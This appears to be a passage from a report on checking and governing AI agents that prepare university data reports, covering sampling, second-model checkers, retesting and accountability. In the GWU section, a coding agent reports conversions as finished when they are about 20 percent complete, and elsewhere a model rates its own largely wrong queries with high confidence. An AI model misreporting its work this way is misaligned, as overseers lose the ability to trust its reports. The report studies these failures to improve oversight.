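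In one test, the agent had to compare first-quarter revenue in two years. Its totals were within about 0.3 percent of the expert's, but it used the wrong table and skipped the breakdown that would explain the change. The more capable version of the agent gave a complete, plausible answer in all 30 of its runs on finance questions, but it failed to use the required table in 15 of them and skipped the breakdown in 27.

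A similar error on campus is calculating a retention rate from live records instead of the census copy. The two rates may nearly match in September and differ by several percentage points in March. An analyst who compares only the September figures would approve a method that gives inaccurate rates later in the year.

The evidence comes from one company, and only the ten finance questions had full model answers. The approach suits recurring reports best, since a university can reuse the model answers.

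### How many reports to review

Analysts can't review everything, so many universities will check a sample. Suppose a share *p* of an agent's reports contain an error, and analysts pick *n* reports at random. The chance that a report has no error is 1 − *p*, so the chance that none of the *n* has one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the sample includes at least one faulty report is therefore:

**1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

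If 2 percent of reports are wrong, the results are:

| Reports reviewed | Reviewers notice | Chance of finding at least one error |
|---:|---|---:|
| 50 | Every error | 64% |
| 149 | Every error | 95% |
| 149 | Half of the errors | 78% |
| 299 | Half of the errors | 95% |

If 2 percent of reports contain an error, a reviewer who notices every error needs to check 149 reports to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A reviewer who notices only half the errors needs to check 299. At 20 minutes per report, this raises the review time from about 50 hours to about 100. Helping reviewers notice more errors, for example by giving them the query and the official totals, may take less time than having them check more reports.

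The formula works only if analysts select the reports at random. If they take the first 50 reports of September, they can't find a fault that began with a software update in October.

Random sampling is poor at finding rare, serious errors. Suppose an agent writes 2,000 reports a year and exactly one would cause a department to receive the wrong budget. A random sample of 150 has a 7.5 percent chance of including it. Every report is equally likely to be checked, although most could do little harm.

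With the same effort, the university can review the riskiest reports first. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 go to the board, leave the university or determine payments. Analysts can review all 100 and a random 50 of the other 1,900. If the budget report is among the 100, an analyst will certainly review it. The university could also prioritize reports that use a new query, differ between runs or cover very small groups.

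The random 50 are still necessary because staff may have misjudged which reports are risky. They also let analysts estimate the overall error rate, if each group is weighted by its size. Suppose analysts find four errors in the 100 risky reports and one in the random 50. At a rate of one in 50, the 1,900 other reports would contain about 38 errors, so the estimated total is 42 errors in 2,000 reports, or 2.1 percent. Dividing the five errors found by the 150 reports reviewed would give 3.3 percent, which is too high because risky reports are overrepresented in the sample.

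### A second model as checker

A second language model can read all 2,000 reports overnight. How much it catches depends heavily on the information it has. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, had Claude Opus 5.5 check another model's answers to 755 questions about solar cells. The researchers knew the correct answers because they had calculated them from the database. For answers that came from SQL queries, the results were:

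| What the checker received | Wrong answers it accepted |
|---|---:|
| The question and the answer | 46.6% |
| The question, the answer, the query and its results | 26.0% |
| The question, the answer and the correct figure | 0.8% |

When the checker was given the query, it detected faults such as an average used in place of a median and a filter that let in the wrong materials, but it still accepted a quarter of the wrong answers. The last row in effect describes a control total, which ordinary software can check by comparing two numbers, without a model. A checker is therefore most useful where no official figure exists, but it is also least reliable there.

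False alarms are another problem. When given the queries and results, the checker rejected 24 percent of the correct answers. If 40 of 2,000 reports are wrong, a checker with these error rates would flag about 30 of them along with 474 correct ones, so analysts would have to read about 500 reports to find 30 errors. *Automated Discovery of Test Oracles for Database Management Systems Using LLMs* (2025) describes the same problem in searches for rare software bugs, where even a low rate of false alarms makes the real bugs hard to find. The error rates may be higher or lower on campus questions than on questions about solar cells.

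The two kinds of mistake, accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones, can also cancel out in the totals. Han and colleagues' checker estimated that 52.2 percent of the SQL answers were correct, close to the true figure of 52.6 percent, because it accepted about as many wrong answers as it rejected correct ones. A university that compared only the totals would overestimate the checker's accuracy.

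An agent's confidence in its own work is a poor substitute for checking that work. Richardson had a model review and revise its queries. The model then gave 99 percent of them a confidence of at least 90 percent, but only 47 percent were correct.

A checker from a different company helps somewhat. On Richardson's scale, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 77 percent as a checker, and combining it with a Claude model raised the score to 82 percent. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that Claude had written. Two reviews by Claude found 43 percent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 57 percent. But the mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

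Adding more checkers helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes are more alike when the models are more accurate and when they come from the same developer. In a test on Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 91 percent.

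Other evidence is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models as checkers of agents' work and found that only 16 to 21 percent of their errors overlapped. The overlap probably depends on the task. Many models will make the same mistake on a legal question with one tempting wrong answer, but they can misjudge a long report in many different ways.

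At a university, the information the models receive may matter more than who made them. If the semantic layer doesn't define retention, neither the agent nor the checker has any way to determine that the measure excludes transfer students, whichever companies built them.

A weak checker can make matters worse. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, examined a checker that a company already used. In a sample made up mostly of queries the checker had flagged, it had rejected 77 percent of the correct ones, often because it mistook legitimate codes such as "E" and "z" for invalid entries. University status codes could easily cause the same mistake. Combining this checker with a better one gave worse results than using the better one alone. Liu and colleagues recommend using three strong checkers and having a person decide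 whenever they disagree, which happened in about 10 percent of cases. Such disagreements are a sensible way to choose some of the reports for analysts to read, alongside the random sample, which can reveal mistakes that all three checkers share.

### Retesting after a change

All these results apply to a specific version of an agent. The University of Minnesota's rule on reviewing changed products applies particularly to new model versions. The security team looks for new connections to outside services, altered security settings and changes in the model's behaviour that could break a security or compliance rule. A new version is the right time for a review, but the rule does not require testing whether the agent's figures are still correct.

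An upgrade may improve some answers and make others worse, so a university can check for this by running its test questions on both the old and new versions. When Kolli and colleagues changed from a fast model to a more capable one, the agent went from giving up early in 73 percent of runs to never doing so. But runs with implausible figures rose from 3 to 16 out of 150, partly because the agent now gave more figures. Similarly, RADAR beat DS-STAR on hard financial questions (47 against 23 percent correct) but did worse on easy ones (81 against 86 percent). Most campus questions are easy, so staff should look at each answer that has changed from right to wrong as well as the average.

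Test questions in every weekly run can also reveal a model update that the vendor did not announce.

### George Washington University's old reports

George Washington University can check reports against known answers because it is replacing a system that already works. It has run Banner, Ellucian's record system, on its own computers for decades and is moving to the cloud version. EDUCAUSE's *Agentic AI and Change Management Lessons for Modernizing Systems*, by Brian Zahn and Eric Markle, who work on the project, describes the move. Staff had to convert hundreds of reports and integrations (programs that pass data between systems). A single integration took six to eight weeks, so the team began using Amazon's coding agent, Kiro.

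At first the agent reported conversions as finished when they were about 20 percent complete. When asked why it had included a piece of code, it sometimes said it had guessed. The team then gave it the system's documentation, examples of working conversions and rules for its output. Markle used it to convert a program that produces PDF letters, and after about four hours he had a version that was 95 percent complete. He would have expected the work to take at least two weeks by hand.

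Staff check a conversion by running the old and new versions and comparing the results. Some used to count records, while others checked a few values. Now the agent writes a script that compares the two files.

Suppose both files list 20,000 students, but the new one gives 300 of them the wrong adviser. Comparing record counts would miss these errors because the totals match. Someone who checks ten students at random has an 86 percent chance of finding none of them, while a script that compares every value finds all 300.

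A comparison script written by an agent needs its own test. Staff can change a few values in one file and confirm that the script finds the changes. They should also compare the old and converted reports on data from several terms, because a fault in how summer courses are handled won't appear in autumn data. A perfect match shows only that the two reports agree. If the old report counted transfer students as new students, the converted one will too.

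Zahn and Markle give no error rate for the finished conversions, and Markle expects the university will still need people who understand what each program does.

### An exploratory count, a board report and a federal submission

How much checking a figure needs depends on how it will be used. Suppose an associate dean preparing for a meeting wants a rough count of the engineering students who take evening classes. If the agent answers 410 and the correct number is 425, the error hardly matters. Board reports and federal submissions need more checking. A board report may lead to a decision to close a programme, and the trustees who read it can't check the figures themselves. A federal submission has legal consequences and follows the government's definitions instead of the university's.

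| Check | Exploratory count | Board report | Federal submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and queries | Approved definitions, new query allowed | Approved definitions and queries | Federal definitions and approved queries |
| Control totals | If an official total exists | Every main figure | Every figure that has one, plus the government's checks |
| Repeated run | Optional | On frozen data | On frozen data |
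| Test questions | Regularly, for the agent as a whole | Before the run | Before the run |
| Limits on the run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Unreviewed" label | Stays on | Until an analyst approves the report | Until the responsible official approves the data |
| Analyst's review | A random sample | Every figure and claim | Every figure, with a second person checking |

Exploratory counts become risky when people reuse them. If the associate dean puts the 410 in a slide for the board, the figure needs the checks for a board report, and its label should include that requirement. The analyst also has to check explanations in a board report. An agent might write that retention rose "because of" a new advising scheme when the data show only that both happened in the same year.

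About 6,000 US institutions report to IPEDS, the federal data system, each year. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs it, requires each institution's chief executive to appoint an official called a "keyholder". According to NCES's *IPEDS 2025-26 Keyholder Handbook* (2025), the keyholder must enter the data, run the system's automatic edit checks, resolve every problem they raise and lock each survey. An agent could prepare the figures, but the keyholder remains responsible for their accuracy.

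The edit checks flag unusual changes from earlier years for institutions to explain, as AIR's *IPEDS* tutorial describes. They catch sudden mistakes well, such as an extra zero. A definition error that the university repeats every year causes no unusual change and can pass each time, so the institution has to find such errors itself. In December 2025, NCES's *This Week In IPEDS (TWII)* (2025) reminded institutions that their data must be verifiable and adequately checked before submission, and it recommended written procedures. An agent's figure can meet this standard if the university has kept the query and the frozen data.

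Some universities add a second approval. For surveys that cover the whole University of Maine System, for example, one official applies a first lock and another applies a second. The second approval helps most if that official recalculates some of the figures before locking the survey.

In 2025 the federal government asked universities for six years of detailed admissions data, much of which they had never had to report. To prepare Missouri State University's submission, staff used a vendor's AI tool to extract data from old transcripts and combine it with admissions records, according to KBIA's *Missouri universities comply with Department of Education student data collections* (2026). Universities that missed the March deadline faced fines of up to $71,545 per violation.

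Control totals can show that the tool processed the right number of transcripts, but not that it read each grade average correctly. Analysts need to check the extracted values against the transcripts for a random sample and for all the hard cases, such as poor scans and foreign grading scales. They also need time to fix the errors they find. CC Daily's *ED reminds colleges about upcoming reporting deadlines* reports that, in another federal collection, the Education Department does not consider a submission complete until the college has resolved every error, and does not accept error correction as a reason for lateness. The department encourages colleges to submit at least a week early. If an agent prepares the data, the university should plan to finish its own checks before that week begins.

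## Who answers for what an agent does

Each university has a keyholder who answers for wrong figures in its federal statistics. Most of agents' work has no such official. When that work goes wrong, the person who used the agent, the office that runs it, the vendor and the data steward can each blame someone else.

### One wrong list and four kinds of responsibility

Suppose a university pays a $1,500 grant from its own funds to students with 90 credits. Every term, an agent in the financial aid office lists the students who qualify, and a clerk approves the list before letters go out. The written rule mentions only "credits", but the student table has separate columns for credits attempted and credits earned.

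For two years the agent used credits earned, as the office intended. Then the vendor replaced the agent's language model without telling its customers, and the agent began to use credits attempted, which include courses that students failed. The clerk had ten minutes to check the new list. Her screen showed each student's name and credit total, but not which column the total came from. She approved the list, and 200 students who did not qualify received letters promising them grants totaling $300,000.

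Someone who asks who was responsible could mean any of four things:

- *Causing* the outcome means contributing to it. The vague rule, the new model and the clerk's approval all contributed.
- *Being responsible for preventing* it means having a duty to stop it from happening. The data steward had a duty to define the term, the aid office to test the agent, and the clerk to check the list.
- *Being answerable* for it means having to explain what happened and make sure that someone puts it right.
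- *Being legally liable* for it means that a court or regulator can order a payment or some other remedy.

These kinds of responsibility often fall on different people. The aid director may have to answer for the letters even if she was on leave when they went out. The university may owe the students money under contract law even if nobody there was careless. The agent helped cause the error, but it cannot have a duty or answer for anything. Burley ties responsibility to the ability to form intentions and take ownership of outcomes, and he calls AI systems agents only because they produce effects.

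### The rule that users answer

The University of Vermont tells staff that if an agent changes, deletes or sends something, they are responsible for making sure the action was appropriate and authorised. Similarly, Wharton assumes that users will be accountable for anything an agent does on their behalf.

There is a good case for holding the user responsible for what an agent does. Only the user knows what she wanted and what she typed. If she uses a browser agent against the rules, she might be the only person at the university who knows about it. Staff who could blame the software would also have less reason to check its work.

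The rule is harder to apply to the aid list, because the agent started on a schedule and not at a user's request. Vermont treats an agent's actions as those of "the person or system account that authorized it", but a student cannot get an explanation from a system account. The clerk is the closest to a user, so in practice the rule would make her answer for the letters.

Wharton's version requires that users know in advance what an agent can do, and that the agent make its actions clear and get the user's acceptance. Wharton also wants training to cover the personal liability users take on, and it concedes that an uninformed user can make a series of reasonable decisions and still expose university data.

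### What the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act covers

Wharton bases its assumption partly on the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for US states from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer.

The passage that Wharton attributes to this Act is actually from a federal law, the E-SIGN Act, in the U.S. Code chapter *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*. It prevents anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, "so long as" the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. The passage therefore depends on other law to determine whose action it was. Another subsection leaves people's other legal rights and duties unchanged, except for requirements for paper and signatures.

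The model law itself is closer to Wharton's rule. Its introductory note says that the actions of machines bind the people who program and use them, whether or not anyone reviewed the transaction. The official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool and add that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results.

However, the "person" whom an agent binds can be a corporation or a government agency. In one of the comments' examples, an employee authorized to do so types her employer's name on an emailed purchase order, and the order counts as the employer's act. By the same reasoning, the 200 letters are the university's, not the clerk's.

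The Act also covers only transactions, which it defines as actions between two or more persons in business, commercial or governmental affairs. An agent that opens the wrong student's record for an adviser has not taken part in a transaction, so the Act does not apply.

The Act also doesn't settle whether the university has to pay the grants. Its special rule on mistakes protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as a student who types an extra zero into an automated loan form. She can undo the result if the agent gave her no chance to correct the error, as long as she reports it promptly, returns what she received and has not benefited from it. That rule doesn't help the university, because the mistake was on its own side. Under the comments to the Act, an agent's own errors generally fall under the ordinary law of mistake.

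The commissioners anticipated programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they expected courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. But the Act supports only the rule that a university cannot disown a letter just because software wrote it, which is narrower than Wharton's rule. The university's own policies determine which employee must answer to it. Wharton can still adopt its rule as a policy, but it needs reasons other than the Act.

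### Whether the user authorised, foresaw and could stop the act

The most natural reason to hold the user responsible for an agent's act is that the user authorised it, could have foreseen it and could have stopped it. Each of these conditions holds for only some agents.

Authorising a task is not the same as authorising every step. The clerk approved letters to students who had earned 90 credits and did not know that the list included anyone else. A user who removes the safeguards has authorised more. Users of TritonAI Harness, UC San Diego's desktop agent, can choose a supervised mode that pauses before file changes or a full-access mode that permits enabled actions without asking. According to UC San Diego's *Plan Your First Project*, the agent starts in an automatic mode unless the user has chosen another. Users who choose full access should answer for that choice, but whoever set the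 default should answer for it.

Vermont warns staff that an agent may act in ways they did not expect, and it still holds them responsible. These positions are compatible up to a point, because a user can foresee that an agent will make some mistake without foreseeing which one. The clerk, for example, could foresee a wrong name on the list, but not that the meaning of "credits" had changed. Foreseeing that mistakes will happen gives users a duty to take precautions, such as limiting the agent's access and planning for surprises, as Vermont advises. It doesn't justify blaming them for a failure that those precautions would not have prevented.

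The clerk could also have stopped the letters by refusing to approve them, but nothing on her screen gave her a reason to refuse. Approvers often miss harmful actions even when the screen describes them plainly. Wharton doubts that even trained users can judge which controls are adequate, and that doubt fits poorly with making them answer for whatever those controls fail to stop.

The user rule therefore suits an agent that one person chose and set up, and can watch. Stanford University's *AI Security Framework (AISF)* limits the rule in roughly this way, by making different people accountable for different categories of agent.

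| Category | Whom the agent acts for | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | One person, through that person's account | The user who deployed it |
| Internal workflow | A department, function or service | The service or business owner |
| External-facing | Stanford, in dealings with applicants, donors or the public | The service or business owner, or the organisation's leader |

Stanford counts students as part of the internal audience, so the aid agent would be an internal workflow agent. The head of the aid service, not the clerk, would answer for the letters.

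### The institution, the vendor and the data steward

The case for holding the institution answerable is that it made the most important decisions. The university chose the agent, connected it to student records, gave the clerk ten minutes and kept the savings. Only the university can change all of these things. The students dealt with the university and probably have no contract with the vendor. The UK's data protection regulator applies the same principle to personal data. The practical weakness of this view is that students need a person to call, so the university still has to name one.

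The vendor is most responsible when it changes a product without notice, because a university cannot schedule a test for a change it does not know about. In the aid case, though, the vendor could not have known that this university meant credits earned, and a few test questions before each run would have revealed the change. It makes sense for the vendor to answer to the university and the university to the students. The contract can require notice of model changes, help with investigations and a share of the cost of errors.

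Even with such a contract, the university has to prove whose action caused the harm. Stanford lists this as an open problem for agents that work through a vendor's service, because the logs must separate the vendor platform's own actions from those it took on Stanford's behalf.

The data steward should answer for the definition, but cannot answer for an agent that ignores a clear one. Rowan University's data team describes a similar fault in EDUCAUSE Review. A staff member asked the course chatbot for all undergraduate courses, and it used the course-level field, which had the value "UG". The staff member said it should have used the section attribute instead. Only one of the two fields had an official meaning. The team then audited its data and removed unused and outdated columns from the material the model learns from. If the steward in the aid case had specified credits earned, or hidden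 the other column from the agent, the new model would have had much less room for error.

### The moral crumple zone

In the aid case, the university might announce a "clerical error". That would be partly true, since the clerk did approve the list, but it would hide everyone else's part. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure she had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

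One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, but the core had too little. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generator, and no indicator showed that a worker had left an important valve closed. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe but had kept the reactor running. Yet within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

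Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes that worsened the accident, but she argues that those mistakes followed from instruments, budgets and rules that other people controlled. The clerk is in a similar position, because someone else designed a screen that left out the one fact she needed.

The usual objection to spreading responsibility is that it can leave nobody answerable. If the clerk, the aid director, the steward and the vendor share the blame equally, each may wait for the others to write to the students. According to another article in EDUCAUSE Review, data governance stalls because the people in charge "cannot agree on who is responsible for what". The *CIO Guide for Managing AI Identities on Campus* (2026), from the vendor QuickLaunch, calls for each agent to have a single named employee as its owner. It blames anonymous or shared ownership for "ghost accounts" and warns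 universities not to repeat the mistake with agents. Stanford is less strict and accepts a team as the owner.

Both worries are justified, and a university can address both. Several people can have a duty to prevent an error, each for the part they control, but one person should have to answer for it. That person needs the power to change the system, which rules out the clerk, because she could not change the definition, the screen or the time she had.

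### Putting the 200 letters right

In the aid case, the aid director would be the owner. She has to make sure the work gets done, but she does not have to do all of it herself.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Stop the agent and hold the payments | The aid director, or a deputy with the same power |
| Recalculate this term's list and check the earlier ones | The aid office's analysts |
| Write to the 200 students | The aid director, in her own name |
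| Decide whether to honour the grants | A senior finance officer, with legal advice |
| Specify "credits earned" in the rule | The data steward |
| Add the source column to the approval screen and test the agent again | The technical team, reporting to the aid director |
| Explain the unannounced change | The vendor |

The students need to hear quickly, before more of them rely on the money. A student who has turned down extra shifts because of the letter is worse off than if it had never come. Since the grant comes from the university's own funds, the university could pay the students who can show they relied on the promise, or all 200. In the second letter, the university should admit the error, tell each student whether the grant stands and name someone who can help.

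The clerk still has to explain what she saw and did. If she had enough time and a clear display but approved the list without reading it, she should answer for that. Her approval would not excuse the people who left the definition vague or never tested the agent.

### How Stanford and other universities keep track

None of this works if the university does not know that the agent exists. Stanford's framework requires a record for every AI system that uses administrative data, such as student or financial records, and for systems that use other high-risk data. The process runs as follows:

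1. The person deploying the agent confirms that the framework covers it and fills in a checklist.
2. She rates the risk as low, moderate or high and chooses one of the three agent categories.
3. If the risk is low or moderate, she certifies the answers herself and can start using the agent immediately.
4. If the risk is high, or the agent comes from an outside supplier that Stanford has not approved, the privacy and information security offices carry out a data risk assessment.
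5. Reviewers who refuse a request must give the specific reason and explain what would fix it.

Before an agent starts work, staff test its kill switch, which halts the agent and releases its permissions. The owner or the security office must be able to revoke its identity in one action. Stanford also requires a new classification if the agent gains data, tools or a wider audience, if its underlying model changes materially, or if an incident or near-miss reveals a new risk. That rule would have covered the aid agent's new model, but only if someone at the university had known about the change. When staff retire an agent, they revoke its credentials and update the record.

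The scheme moves quickly because most people certify their own agents. Stanford can discipline people who certify inaccurately, but an honest deployer may still underestimate a risk. Stanford describes the framework as neither a policy nor a mandate. It does not report how many agents have a record or how many requests reviewers have refused.

Other registers cover less. The one described in University of Maryland, Baltimore's *Ensuring Safe and Responsible Use of AI on Campus* lists approved applications. Staff submit a form, which a security, compliance and privacy group reviews with the departments concerned. The list helps staff choose a tool, but one approved tool can run hundreds of agents with different owners. The University of North Texas System's *Current Projects Overview* presents AI tools and agents publicly, with the intended uses of each.

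A register also needs a way to remove agents that nobody wants any more. QuickLaunch would not let an agent operate until its entry includes a condition that ends its authorisation, such as a time limit. With a time limit, someone has to decide whether to renew the agent, whereas Stanford's triggers depend on someone noticing a change. Rowan reviews each use of AI every quarter with a short form that covers the data, the definitions and the audit trail. More campuses will soon have to make such choices. The State University of New York has given its campuses until 31 December 2026, with a possible two-month extension, to adopt policies that clarify roles and responsibilities for AI, as EdTech (2026) reports.

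### Staff-built tools and separate vendor agents

UC San Diego encourages staff without a technical background to build their own tools, which makes it harder to track who owns each tool. Campus Technology's *Supporting Citizen Developers and AI Innovation at UC San Diego* (2026) mentions an automated way to match student transcripts and a check-in tool that replaced a commercial product in the passport office.

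UC San Diego expects more of a tool as more people depend on it. A prototype stays with its builder and uses approved sample data. A team workflow needs someone to check its output and a way to return to manual work. A campus service, which people outside the team use, must have a named owner, a security and privacy review, monitoring and a support path before launch. An enterprise service goes through a formal approval process. The review checklist in the university's *Citizen developers* guide also includes a named owner and a way to disable the tool, and the guide calls for human review of any action that changes an official record or sends a message on someone else's behalf.

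But tools rarely grow in such clear steps. Suppose an aid officer builds a workflow that finds missing documents in her own cases, and she is its named owner. Four colleagues start to use it, then the admissions office does, and a year later she takes a job elsewhere. The workflow still runs every morning, though nobody ever launched it as a campus service. A university could prevent this by linking the register to its staff records, so that when an owner leaves, the agent stops after a short warning period unless someone else takes it over.

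Even a well-run service involves several groups. At UC San Diego, a platform team is responsible for the shared models and their reliability, a solutions team for workflow design and evaluation, and the campus service owner for the business process and the approved data. Staff therefore know whom to call about each kind of fault. Students should need only one contact, and the service owner is the obvious choice.

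Vendors' agents create a different gap in responsibility. Rowan's team warns that two products can give different enrolment totals. Each product may have a careful owner who can show that her figure is correct under its filters, but nobody is responsible for resolving the difference. The products often keep separate logs too, so explaining the difference may take both vendors. A university can solve this by assigning an owner to each official figure as well as to each agent. The steward for enrolment data would then decide which total is official and could require both product owners to use it or label theirs differently.

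### A route for students to appeal

United States University's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* requires notice, correction, complaint and appeal protections when high-impact AI deals with students. Notice has to come first, because a student who does not know that an agent prepared an aid list has no reason to ask whether it misread her record.

An appeal also has to reach someone who can change the result and who did not approve it. In the aid case, some of the 200 students may believe they qualify, perhaps because the university never recorded credits they transferred from another college. An officer outside the aid team could check those credits by hand. Until she decides, the university should not try to recover money it has already paid.

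Security rules can limit what a university discloses about an agent. For high-risk systems, Stanford's framework generally allows public disclosure only of the fact that the system exists, since details about models and vendors could help attackers. To appeal, a student needs to know which of her records the university used, what rule it applied and who can correct a mistake, but she does not need details about models and vendors. The university can tell her what she needs to know without describing how the agent works.
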